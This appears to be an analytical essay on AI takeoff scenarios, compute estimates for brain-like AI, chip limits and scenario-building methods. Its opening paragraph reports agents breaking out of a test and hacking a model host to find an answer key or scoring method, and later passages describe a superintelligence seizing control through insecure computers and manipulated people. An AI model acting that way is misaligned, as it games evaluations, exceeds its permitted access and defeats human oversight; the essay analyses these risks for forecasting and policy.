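The scenario has leading developers adopt neuralese in 2027, so events in 2026 can't yet settle whether they will. But an incident in July 2026 showed a limit of readable records. A group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 80,000 Hours describes them as looking for an answer key, while METR, which studied the agents' reasoning and messages, thought they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI took about a week to work out that its own agents were probably responsible. The records helped people understand the attack afterwards, but preventing it would have required a person or another AI to read them as the agents wrote them.

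### AI 2040 and technical surprises

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second scenario, *AI 2040*. It describes a plan the group recommends, called Plan A, rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to slow down AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group gives something like this a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does.

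Plan A deals with technical uncertainty mainly by allowing more time. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the way AI works could change fundamentally several times before superintelligence, and that developers might have to stop and start again after each change. The plan therefore doesn't require a particular safety method to succeed by a particular date. Countries pause in the mid-2030s, when AI matches the best human experts, and can extend the pause indefinitely if nobody has solved the safety problem. They also publish their research so outsiders can examine each new type of AI. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as saying companies should be open about "everything but the model weights".

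The most common objection is that superintelligence isn't coming soon, so none of this is needed. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a survey of the responses, thezvi calls this the loudest objection and in some ways the best. If the critics are right, governments would bear the burden of a slowdown long before they needed one.

Plan A is flexible about software but much less so about hardware. Inspectors can enforce the deal because about 99% of AI compute is in data centres too large to hide, and because a secret project with smuggled chips would be too slow to catch up. If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the data centres that the other has built since signing it. All of this assumes that the most capable AI will keep needing an enormous number of chips.

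A reader of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* asked what would happen if a secret project developed a brain-like design that needed far less compute. The reply was that such sudden improvements have been rare, and that nobody had explained why Plan A would make them more common. But the risk could still be serious over a long pause. If the chance of someone finding such a design is 3% each year, it is 26% over ten years. Plan A might also raise the yearly chance, because it publishes the leading companies' methods and later has vast numbers of expert-level AIs do alignment research, which could accidentally produce such a design.

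## Byrnes's scenario of a new type of AI that needs little compute

Plan A would be very hard to enforce if someone found a brain-like design that ran on a handful of chips. Steven Byrnes, who works on making such designs safe, expects that someone eventually will. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he describes how a small group could take an obscure research method to superintelligence in two years or less. ("Foom" is slang for a very sudden takeoff, and "doom" for human extinction.)

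### Why language models might not be the final type

Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people in AI safety and governance treat large language models (LLMs) as on a smooth path to superintelligence. He thinks LLMs will never reach it, even with more data, more training and better tools. He points out that people can found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without help from any other intelligent species, but he expects that LLMs will always need people to step in.

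Byrnes doesn't try to prove that a better method exists, but he offers the human brain as evidence. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and he considers it more or less a single learning algorithm. The instructions for building it have to fit in our genome, which is fairly small, and evolution had little time to change them after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this same brain design invented farming, computers and rockets. He concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has discovered yet.

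LLMs get most of their ability by imitating human text. This gives them a lot of knowledge quickly, but Byrnes thinks it also limits them to roughly what people already know. A brain-like AI would work things out for itself. He compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. Deaf children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language invented one together, and he doubts that an LLM trained without any grammatical text would do the same.

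### What the brain suggests about compute

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes estimates how much computing a human-level AI would need. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on a signal at most about once a second. If each signal counts as one calculation, the brain does up to 10¹⁴ calculations a second. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, does 8.3 × 10¹³.

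Byrnes considers this estimate generous, because engineers could copy the brain's algorithm without simulating its neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers almost instantly, but would take far longer to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. He gives a 75% chance that one gaming PC could run a human-level AI at human speed, once researchers had spent a few years improving the algorithm.

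Training would also be cheap. If it takes 20 years (6.3 × 10⁸ seconds) to raise a competent engineer, the brain's total is

10¹⁴ × 6.3 × 10⁸ = 6.3 × 10²² calculations.

The brain's 20 years of calculations add up to about 300 times less compute than GPT-4 needed, and Byrnes's own guess is 1,000 times less. Davidson's median estimate for AGI with 2020 algorithms was about 16 trillion times the brain's total. Ten H100s running at their peak speed could do those 20 years of calculations in 18 days.

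The estimate could easily be too low. One commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objects that only a few of the brain's connections are active at any moment, while a graphics card reaches its top speed only on dense blocks of multiplications. Memory is another problem. Byrnes first guessed that an adult brain stores at most 10 gigabytes, but after a reader mentioned Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books, he raised this limit to 100, which is more than the 24 gigabytes on an RTX 4090. The researcher Jacob Cannell thinks training would take about 1,000 graphics cards because of the memory it needs. Byrnes stands by his overall estimate, and even 1,000 cards would be far fewer than AI companies use for their largest models.

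### Hardware overhang

A *hardware overhang* exists when the world already has more than enough chips to run a type of AI that nobody yet knows how to build. Whoever finds the missing algorithm can run many copies immediately, without waiting for new factories. The table shows how many human-level AIs 100,000 H100s could run at peak speed, using three estimates of the compute each AI needs.

| Estimate | Calculations per second for one AI | Copies on 100,000 H100s |
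|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | 10¹⁴ | 4 million |
| Davidson | 10¹⁶ | 40,000 |
| Median forecast on Metaculus, early 2023 | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 1,300 |

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that building AGI sooner could make takeoff slower, because fewer spare chips would be available for it. Byrnes replies that it is too late for that, because if a gaming PC is enough for AGI, the world already has far too many suitable chips for anyone to keep track of. A delay would still increase the number of AGI copies that could run. If the stock of chips grew 2.6-fold a year, waiting five years would multiply it by about 120. Byrnes would accept this in exchange for more time to work on safety.

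### Why there would be little warning

Byrnes guesses that once the new method does anything impressive, superintelligence will take at most another 30 person-years of research, or two years for a team of 15. In *AI 2027*, a similar advance takes millions of person-years, and the copies of Agent-4 alone supply 15 million a year.

His estimate is so low partly because a new method will attract little attention or money until it can do something LLMs can't. By then it must have learned to use language and do difficult intellectual work without simply imitating people. He thinks getting that far is most of the development work. Developers could then make it larger and faster, or run many copies that share what they learn. If they got stuck, they could look for ideas in 100,000 existing papers on the brain.

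Byrnes explains the difference with a formula from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort and skill that go into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. In LLM-based scenarios such as *AI 2027*, improvements get harder to find, but AIs doing the research increase optimisation power even faster. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be low, so a few people could make rapid progress without AI's help. The takeoff he describes doesn't need an intelligence explosion, although one could shorten it further.

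Byrnes estimates that superintelligence will follow the first impressive results by zero to two years. At the low end, a single training run reaches both in the same week. The developers may never release an early version, because they don't need the revenue to buy chips and would rather spend their time improving the AI.

### Would the new method arrive in a jump?

Profitable technologies rarely improve in large jumps, because many people are already looking for ways to improve them. If a much better kind of AI were possible, someone would probably have found at least part of it by now. Byrnes accepts that large jumps are rare, but lists some useful ideas that people could have had years earlier, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that remains unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. These examples show that people can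 overlook a good idea for a long time, but not that the idea would go from useless to world-changing in two years.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes a more specific objection in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects weaker versions of the new method to come first, perhaps combined with LLMs. Because he expects these versions to be inefficient, he thinks they would first become useful on very large clusters. He thinks more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a much bigger cluster to train an AI that can do large parts of AI research.

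Greenblatt also disputes the comparison with AlphaZero. Go programs took years to get from the level of ordinary players to that of the best. AlphaZero's results suggest that going from a skilled player to far beyond any human takes 30 to 300 times more compute. That climb is about 5.5 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ in skill). For AI in general, Greenblatt expects each tenfold increase in compute to add only about 1.2 standard deviations when AI is near the level of top humans. At that rate, the same climb would take

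10^(5.5 ÷ 1.2) ≈ 38,000 times more compute.

How much this slows takeoff depends on how many chips the first good version needs. If it runs on ten H100s, a 300-fold increase takes 3,000, which a well-funded group could rent within days. A 38,000-fold increase takes 380,000, which only the largest companies could supply. If the first good version already needs the whole of the biggest data centre, as Greenblatt's argument suggests, there are no spare chips, and further progress has to wait for better algorithms or new hardware. The hardware overhang therefore makes takeoff sudden only if the method is efficient early on.

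Byrnes agrees that the new AI will work badly before it works well. But he thinks the bad versions won't do anything that LLMs can't already do, so few people will notice them. He also doubts that adding imitation would help, since a student who automatically repeated whatever she heard would probably learn less. Greenblatt replies that people do learn from imitation, and that LLMs can use what they learn from it in new situations.

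Another commenter points out that evolution keeps changes only if they are useful at the time. The brain may therefore combine about 20 innovations, and an AI with half of them should already be useful. Someone else replies that engineers copying a modern steam engine piece by piece might have nothing that works until they add the last piece, even though the original inventors improved the steam engine gradually.

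Byrnes returned to the dispute in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He estimates that better learning algorithms have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, not counting the transformer (the network design behind today's LLMs) and its basic settings. If researchers got most of the available efficiency soon after finding the transformer, they might do the same after finding a brain-like method. He relies heavily on an MIT study. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary by the study's researchers, reports that most of the efficiency gains came from innovations that help more as training runs get larger.

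Byrnes says he isn't an expert on training LLMs and doesn't consider the comparison strong evidence. The comparison also measures the wrong thing for this dispute, because even if researchers quickly make a new method efficient, they may need much longer to find out everything it can do. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* notes that LLMs became capable of advanced mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for correct answers. That took several years after the transformer appeared.

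Greenblatt gives a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 H100s goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, ahead of any larger group. Byrnes allows up to two years, so the 3% covers only the most extreme version of his scenario. Greenblatt also gives a 10% chance that a sudden gain worth at least two years of normal progress happens before AI can do all AI research, and a 20% chance that one happens before extremely powerful superintelligence. Those odds seem more reasonable than Byrnes's confidence in a jump, but they are high enough that a scenario writer shouldn't ignore the possibility.

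### Language models in 2026

One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* argued that the success of LLMs is the only reason anyone expects superintelligence soon. If LLMs stall, the reader sees little reason to expect a better method within ten years, since neuroscientists have been looking for the brain's algorithm for a long time. Greenblatt answered that computing has recently become cheap enough for many groups to run experiments that use as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime. He estimates that such an experiment takes about 3 × 10²³ calculations, which cost roughly $200,000 in 2025 and should cost $30,000 five years later. He still gives only about a 20% chance of AGI within a decade if LLM progress stalls. Byrnes guesses 5 to 25 years and admits that nobody knows.

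LLM progress hasn't stalled so far. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reported that GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics benchmarks, but not on software engineering. Such results are compatible with Byrnes's scenario, because he accepts that LLMs may keep improving at some things while staying bad at others, as chess programs do. No LLM is known to have built a billion-dollar company without human help.

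LLMs' growing role in research is harder to fit with Byrnes's view. He predicted that they would remain useful tools, like search engines, and would never become independent researchers. Anthropic's report that AI did 26% of its research and development with only high-level supervision suggests they are already more than that. But how much they add is uncertain. METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) notes that AI has helped to solve difficult optimisation problems, some in AI research, but that these contributions are hard to compare with human effort, and that people are more likely to report successes than failures.

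Researchers also disagree about *continual learning*, the ability to keep learning from experience after training. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called its absence a "huge huge problem", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought continual learning might be easier than it seems. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that for most practical purposes an LLM could just keep good notes and reread them. If so, LLMs could do without one of the abilities that Byrnes expects the new AI to have.

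The evidence from 2026 therefore weakens Byrnes's claim about the limits of LLMs more than his claim that a much more efficient method exists. LLMs could reach AGI and a later method could still be what produces superintelligence. Greenblatt gives a 65% chance that, if AGI arrives before 2035, LLMs will basically have scaled up to it, but tentatively only 30% that the same approach will produce superintelligence. LLMs might even discover the new method. Byrnes says this would hardly change the safety problem. It would change the scenario, though, because people would have lived with very capable AI before the jump to superintelligence.

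### The same endpoint by a different route

The table compares Byrnes's scenario with the trend-based ones. The takeoff times are only roughly comparable, because they start from different points.

| | Scenarios based on compute trends | Byrnes's scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | Superintelligence | Superintelligence |
| Length of takeoff | Months in *AI 2027*; a median of about three years in Davidson's model | Two years at most, and possibly a week |
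| Warning | Increasingly capable AI in wide use | Very little, because the new AI seems unimpressive until late |
| Groups able to build it | A few companies with huge data centres | Tens of thousands, once the method is known |
| Likely goals | Partly human-like from imitation, though later training may distort them | Ruthless and indifferent to people, without a breakthrough in safety |

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that the way the new AI learns will lead it to pursue its goals without caring whether anyone lives or dies, unless there is a conceptual breakthrough. An LLM picks up some human habits from the text it imitates, but a brain-like AI would depend much more on its *reward function*, the rule that scores what it does. Nobody knows how to write one that reliably makes an AI care about people. The race version of *AI 2027* ends in catastrophe even without brain-like AI, but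 Byrnes thinks brain-like AI makes that outcome much more likely.

Power might become concentrated even though many groups could build the new AI. Byrnes expects the first superintelligence to find a huge number of unused opportunities, such as poorly protected computers and people it can manipulate. It might take control before a second group had finished training its own. Forethought concludes that a software explosion favours whoever owns the most chips. In this scenario, that would be wrong about who reaches superintelligence first, though one developer or AI could still become dominant.

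### Limits on large chip clusters

Suppose governments require inspections of every cluster with more than 1,000 H100s, and a smaller cluster runs at a third of its peak speed. The next table shows how long a group with a cluster just under the limit would need to train three types of AI.

| AI | Training calculations | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 6 months |
| The largest model *AI 2027*'s new data centres can train | 10²⁸ | 240 years |
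| A brain-like AI, from the estimate above | 6.3 × 10²² | 13 hours |

The limit works well against a secret attempt to train the largest LLM but hardly affects a brain-like AI. Inspectors would have to check small university laboratories to stop a group with ten H100s, and people's homes to stop someone with a gaming PC. If Cannell is right that training takes about 1,000 graphics cards, a somewhat stricter limit might be enough. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* points out that an old home computer is almost certainly safe and a top supercomputer almost certainly isn't, but that there is no established theory for finding the safe limit between them.

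Better algorithms would weaken the limit on the LLM route too. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, then after about five years a group under the limit could match the 10²⁸ model with a year of training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed has recently fallen 16- to 60-fold a year, which would shorten the five years to between 16 months and two years. A critic replied in the comments that this result comes mainly from including a few unusually inefficient models. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts algorithmic progress at only 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed. At that rate the limit would last more than 11 years.

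Byrnes thinks that knowing where the big data centres are would help governments only slightly. He also worries that campaigns against LLMs will benefit people trying to replace LLMs, who can present their own work as the safer alternative. A limit on large clusters could have a similar effect by making methods that need few chips more valuable. Governments could try to restrict research on small experimental models instead, but he thinks this is too unlikely to be worth discussing. He would rather have researchers work on safety and testing now, while brain-like AI still looks irrelevant.

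Chip limits could have more effect in Greenblatt's version of a new method. If early versions need a large cluster, a limit would delay them until the algorithms became more efficient. But the first version to appear might then run on a small cluster, with many more chips available for it to expand onto. The limit would gain time but create a larger hardware overhang, and the extra time would be useful only if people used it to prepare.

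Someone who is unsure which route will succeed can still support the limit. Suppose the limit would halve the risk of catastrophe if superintelligence needs large clusters and do nothing otherwise. If the two routes are equally dangerous and there is a 70% chance that superintelligence needs large clusters, the limit reduces the total risk by 35%. That could be well worth having, but a government that relied on the limit alone would have no protection against the route that needs little compute.

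### What a compute trend takes for granted

A new learning algorithm would disrupt Davidson's model much more than a new chip would, because it could change how much an AI's abilities improve with extra compute. Byrnes points out that even transformers and an older type of neural network improve at different rates as compute increases. The rate for a brain-like AI could differ even more.

There is good evidence that compute matters for LLMs. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 and found that differences in training compute explained 80–90% of the performance differences among the leading ones. But all the models were LLMs, so the result can't show what another type of AI would do with the same compute.

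We can't use the trend in compute to date Byrnes's scenario either. By his estimate, GPT-4's developers used hundreds of times more compute in 2022 than a brain-like AI would have needed. They lacked the algorithm, and the growth in compute doesn't show when someone will find it. An author who writes that AI takes over research once training compute reaches 10³⁰ calculations doesn't name a technology, but still assumes one that needs that much compute.

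## How to write a scenario that survives a change of hardware

A scenario can depend on a technology without naming it, as Davidson's does. Even a scenario as specific as Hanson's has some conclusions that hold for other machines. The table compares all seven cases in this way.

| Case | What it fixes | What it leaves open | What survives a change of technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's and Nordhaus's price trends | Computing per dollar keeps rising | The type of machine | Cheaper parallel computing, but not faster serial computing |
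| Bostrom's five paths | The endpoint, superintelligence | The path and the date | Eventual arrival, if any path works, but not how well the builders understand the result |
| Hanson's ems | Emulated human brains | The date | Pay that falls towards the cost of running a mind, but not love, leisure or respect for property |
| Davidson's model | The effective compute that AGI needs | Chips, and how much of the gain comes from software | Research that speeds up as AI takes over more of it, but not the length of the takeoff |
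| Forethought's three loops | AI that can do research, and the delays in training, chipmaking and building | Which loops accelerate | Power for whoever controls the inputs AI can't replace, but not the list of countries |
| *AI 2027* | Dates, companies, chips and a way of reasoning | Which of two endings follows | AI takeover if five conditions hold, but not the year or the weapon |
| Byrnes's brain-like AI | A learning algorithm that needs little compute | Who finds it, and when | Little warning on any common chip, unless early versions need a huge cluster |

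Conclusions that survive a change of hardware depend on what the hardware does, such as making copying easy or keeping researchers waiting. An author can therefore name as many machines as the story needs, as long as it is clear which property of each machine the conclusion depends on.

### A procedure

Suppose an author is writing about a safety regulator that can't keep up with an AI laboratory. An audit takes six months. The laboratory has handed its research over to AI and replaces its best system every three months, so each audit describes a system two generations out of date. The author imagines the laboratory running on photonic processors. The following steps show how much of the story depends on those processors.

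1. State the conclusion in a form that could turn out to be false. "The regulator falls behind" is too vague, but anyone could check whether "each audit describes a system at least two generations old".
2. List what the conclusion needs. Here it needs AI that can do the laboratory's research, a new system at least every three months, audits that take at least six, and a laboratory that doesn't wait for them.
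3. Replace each named technology with the quantity it supplies. The photonic processors become "10,000 times the effective compute of 2027" and "a training run that takes no more than three months".
4. Find at least two routes to each quantity. Conventional chips, larger budgets and better algorithms might together supply the same effective compute.
5. Look for shared preconditions. Photonic and conventional chips both need electricity, and both routes need investors.
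6. Run the substitution test. Swap one technology for another, work through the consequences, and note which conclusions change.
7. Keep one detailed route as an illustration, and label it as one.
8. Say what would refute the scenario.

The next table applies the substitution test to the audit story.

| Replacement | Time between generations | Is each audit still two generations late? |
|---|---|---|
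| Conventional chips | 3 months | Yes, though the story may start later |
| Chips that factories must make afresh for each generation | 12 months | No, the audit finishes first |
| A brain-like AI that trains on ten chips | Perhaps weeks | There may be no audit, because the regulator doesn't know the laboratory exists |
| Brain emulations | As long as it takes to edit a brain | Unclear |

The audit story depends on the laboratory being able to train each new system on machines it already has. If each generation needs new chips, the conclusion reverses, even though the AI itself is unchanged. An author who asked only whether photonic chips were plausible would probably have missed this.

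Authors should list the hardware substitutions a scenario permits before its predictions can be checked. Otherwise they can excuse any failed prediction by substituting another machine afterwards, which makes the scenario impossible to prove wrong.

### Climate scenarios that start from a level

Climate scientists have used a similar method since about 2010. Before that, they mostly worked in sequence, with each group waiting for the one before it. One group wrote scenarios of population, economic growth and technology and estimated the resulting emissions. Climate modellers used those estimates to project the climate, and other researchers used the projections to study the effects on people and nature.

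In *The next generation of scenarios for climate change research and assessment* (2010), Moss, Edmonds and colleagues describe a process that begins with four levels of *radiative forcing*, the change in the balance between the energy reaching the Earth and the energy leaving it. The levels, called Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs), are about 2.6, 4.5, 6 and 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100. Climate modellers can calculate how each level would affect the weather, while economists work out which combinations of population, technology and policy would lead to it.

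Several routes can reach the same level because emissions are a product of several factors:

carbon emissions = people × energy per person × carbon per unit of energy

Twelve billion people who each use 60 gigajoules a year emit as much carbon as six billion who each use 120, if they burn the same fuels. You can therefore run a climate model without specifying which of these worlds it describes. Similarly, a scenario can specify an amount of effective compute without specifying the combination of factors that produces it.

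The researchers who chose the levels also made two decisions that scenario writers could copy. They spaced the levels far enough apart for climate models to give clearly different results, and they chose an even number so that nobody could treat the middle one as the forecast.

Fixing the level doesn't make the rest of the scenario reliable. Four teams with four different models produced the RCPs, so a difference in farmland between two of them may come from the models rather than the climate policies. All four teams also assumed that governments would tighten air pollution rules as incomes rose. A reader might therefore mistake the falling pollution in all four scenarios for a robust result, when it came from a shared assumption.

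The highest level, RCP8.5, led to a long dispute. It combined rapid population growth with heavy fossil fuel use and no climate policy, and many people treated it as the path the world was on. *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy, 2020) defended it as useful for estimating risks up to the middle of the century. Critics replied that newer scenarios with lower forcing matched near-term emissions better. In 2022 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) concluded that scenarios like RCP8.5 help researchers explore extreme risks, but that nobody should present them as business as usual (quoted in Climate Matters' *RCP-8.5*).

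In 2026 the researchers who design the IPCC's scenarios dropped this level. In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster quote those researchers' explanation that such high emissions "have become implausible", partly because of trends in the cost of renewable energy. The president of the United States responded that the United Nations had admitted its projections were wrong.

RCP8.5 involved a claim about what would happen to the climate at 8.5 watts per square metre and a separate claim that the world could plausibly get there. Cheap solar panels don't affect the first claim, but they make reaching that level much less likely. A takeoff scenario that begins with a 10,000-fold gain in effective compute has the same weakness. The author may be right about what happens at that level, but the scenario is of little practical use if there is no plausible way to reach it.

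### Building scenarios from combinations

Radiative forcing is a single number, but the outcome of a takeoff depends on factors with no common unit, such as which country leads and whether developers can control their AI. *Morphological analysis* handles this by listing the important factors, giving each a few possible values, forming every combination, and discarding those that make no sense.

*The future of AI*, published in July 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used this method to build five scenarios. The think tank began with 25 factors and cut them to nine, trying to keep factors that don't simply cause one another. It left out chip shortages, for example, because they matter mainly by delaying the automation of AI research, which was already on the list, and job losses because they follow largely from what AI can do.

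Each of the nine remaining factors is either true or false, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations. That is too many to judge one at a time, so the researchers looked for pairs and triplets of values that don't fit together. For example, they considered an escalating AI race between the United States and China implausible if AI hadn't automated AI research. Ruling out that pair removes 2⁷ = 128 combinations, because the other seven factors can take any values.

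The researchers ruled out another 48 combinations, in which a clear front-runner is at least a year ahead of its competitors, America's lead over China is less than a year, and no international agreement restricts AI. But the Centre for Future Generations' definition of a narrow lead also includes cases where the American developer is behind. The filter therefore excludes a possible future in which a Chinese company leads by a year without an agreement, because the researchers assumed that any front-runner would be American.

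Some of the discarded futures were plausible. The researchers dropped the case in which powerful AI is free to download and nobody misuses it on a large scale, because they thought policymakers had more to learn from cases of misuse. That is reasonable for a planning exercise, but it means readers can't estimate how likely misuse is by counting the remaining scenarios, and the researchers gave no probabilities.

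They then grouped similar combinations into about ten storylines, wrote each one year by year, and revised them using comments from 20 outside experts. The five resulting scenarios, each with two endings, range from a plateau, in which AI remains useful but narrow, to a takeoff.

None of the nine factors is a particular kind of hardware. Automated research, for instance, means that AI can make the whole process of AI development at least three times as fast, and a photonic computer or a brain emulation could also do that. The definition of a powerful downloadable model is less durable, because it requires more than 10²⁷ calculations in training. Byrnes estimates that a brain-like AI would need about 10²³ or less, so it wouldn't count as powerful even if it could design weapons. A definition based on what the model can do would avoid this problem.

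The UK's Government Office for Science has used the same method twice, which gives some evidence of how long such scenarios last. In 2023 it combined five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, into 32 futures. It cut these to 13, and experts voted for the best five. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates those five after three years in which chatbots became agents that can work for hours. The office rewrote every scenario but kept the uncertainties almost unchanged, apart from separating job losses from the adoption of AI. It described outcomes in 2030 instead of particular models, which could soon be out of date. The list of uncertainties has proved durable, though headings as broad as "capability" and "security" would still apply after almost any change in the technology.

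In two of the new scenarios, AI is at the same level in 2030 and still struggles with open-ended work, but for different reasons. In Slow Burn, limited compute, limited data and the limits of current AI designs slow progress. In Open Frontier, international conflict disrupts the supply of chips. The reason matters a great deal for the following decade, because a peace agreement could restore the supply of chips but wouldn't fix a flawed design. An author who continues a story beyond the chosen level therefore has to explain how the world got there.

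### Limits that apply to any machine

Another way to avoid relying on a particular machine is to ask which limits would apply to all of them. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, a translation of a 2018 Japanese paper, describes six:

- whether machines can act without human instructions;
- whether they can improve their own design;
- how much energy computing takes;
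- how long it takes to develop and test new hardware;
- how hard it is to stay ahead of rivals;
- how far signals have to travel.

These limits lead to four possible outcomes. If machines never learn to act without instructions, they remain below the human level. If they do learn, but other limits keep any one of them from pulling decisively ahead, the result is an "ecosystem" of AI systems that depend on each other and that nobody can switch off. One system dominates the world only if it overcomes or avoids all six limits. In the fourth outcome, domination is technically possible, but treaties or rivalries prevent it.

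Some of the limits come with numbers that hold for many kinds of hardware. At room temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Takahashi estimates that a brain does 10¹⁶ calculations a second on about 10 watts, or 10⁻¹⁵ joules per calculation, which is enough energy to erase about 350,000 bits. So physics seems to leave plenty of room for computers as efficient as brains. An author can rely on that without knowing how anyone would build them. (Computers that don't erase information, including some quantum ones, could use even less energy.)

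The speed of light sets a similar limit. A signal takes at least 20 milliseconds to make the round trip between two data centres 3,000 kilometres apart. To a mind running a thousand times faster than ours, that would feel like 20 seconds. A faster chip would make the wait feel longer, so a scenario in which a single fast mind is spread across a continent needs an explanation of how its parts stay coordinated.

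Takahashi also argues that a small advantage in computing rarely gives decisive control, because in many problems the computing required grows much faster than the size of the problem. If each extra step of prediction takes ten times as much computing, an AI with a hundred times its rival's hardware can predict only two steps further. A lucky lead could still become permanent if the leader used it to gain more resources before others caught up.

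The weakness is in Takahashi's starting assumptions that inventions spread to everyone after a certain time and that imbalances of power eventually even out. These assumptions already make a world of many competing systems more likely. If a leading laboratory could keep its methods secret for years, the conclusion might change even if all six limits stayed the same.

### Why keep one detailed route

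Specific details make a scenario less likely to happen exactly as written, as with *AI 2027*, but they are still worth including because they expose mistakes that general statements hide.

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) recommends testing a proposed policy by trying to write a plausible story in which it helps. The writer keeps asking what happens next, and whether everyone in the story has already done what best serves their interests. When the group wrote about a pause agreed between the United States and China, it realised that neither side could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. It then added, earlier in the story, a crash programme to develop that technology.

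Asking the same questions exposes weak assumptions about hardware. Suppose a start-up invents a chip that does a hundred times as much computing for the same manufacturing cost. Every large AI company will want it, so the start-up can charge more for it. If the chip sells for 20 times the price of an ordinary one, its buyers get only five times as much computing per dollar. A scenario in which one laboratory gets the full hundredfold gain needs a reason why nobody outbid that laboratory.

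One reader of *Scenario Scrutiny* objected that leaders often act on pride or impulse instead of their interests. That is a good reason to try the story with an irrational leader too, but the original test still has some use. The AI Futures Project accepts that readers can't tell which details matter from a story alone. It suggests adding notes and boxes, and proposing policies that would work in many other futures.

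*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (Denain and Ho, 2026) makes a stronger case for detail. Denain and Ho complain that people who expect AI to produce nanotechnology or giant structures in space have thought hard about how capable AI might be, but hardly at all about how difficult those things are to build. They recommend *exploratory engineering*, working out one plausible way to build a future technology and then varying the assumptions about AI. The researcher Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system that robots could build and found that it might double in size within weeks.

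A single detailed route can support a general conclusion if it sets a lower limit on what is possible. If a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could build a technology in a few years, then a billion smarter ones presumably could too, whatever hardware they ran on. But a failed route is only weak evidence that the technology is impossible, because another design might work. Denain and Ho list several past successes for exploratory engineering but admit that they chose examples to support their case.

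The general and detailed versions of a scenario also have different uses. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes each risk by broad features, such as whether the harm is intentional, and then traces one step-by-step example. The broad features can be used to find safeguards for many situations, while the example shows where a particular safeguard could interrupt the chain of events.

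### A 10,000-fold gain in effective compute

The audit story needs 10,000 times the effective compute of 2027, the size of the gap in Davidson's best guess. The time this takes is

years = log(10,000) ÷ log(growth per year).

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that physical training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and that better algorithms contribute a further 3-fold gain. Together these increase effective compute 13.5-fold a year, or 1.13 orders of magnitude, so growth of four orders of magnitude takes 4 ÷ 1.13 = 3.5 years. Like the earlier calculations, this one leaves out any help from AI.

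They also estimate that the computing a dollar buys rises 1.35-fold a year. The sums below treat the remaining 3.3-fold growth as higher spending.

The writer can use these figures to remove one trend at a time. The third column assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate whatever happens to hardware, and the last column drops that assumption.

| What changes | Growth per year, if algorithms are independent | Years to a 10,000-fold gain | Years if algorithms improve only as fast as physical compute allows |
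|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.5× | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Computing stops getting cheaper | 10× | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Spending stops growing | 4.05× | 6.6 | 17.7 |
| Physical compute stops growing | 3× | 8.4 | Never |
| A new chip gives a hundredfold gain at once | 13.5× afterwards | 1.8 | 1.8 or less |

The date moves by only six months if chips stop getting cheaper, but by more than three years if investors stop raising their budgets. An author worried about silicon chips should therefore probably spend more time on investment.

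The hundredfold chip also has to reach the laboratory. If it arrives after one year and everything else continues as usual, the total is still 1.8 years, because ordinary growth supplies the other hundredfold gain over that time. If it arrives after two years, the laboratory reaches its target on the day it switches the chip on. The laboratory reaches its target later if it stops buying old chips while it waits. If only its algorithms improve during a one-year wait, the total is about 2.3 years.

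A chip that calculates a hundred times faster may also speed up training by much less. If a tenth of the training time is spent moving data, and the new chip doesn't speed that up, training becomes only about nine times faster. Reaching the target then takes 2.7 years.

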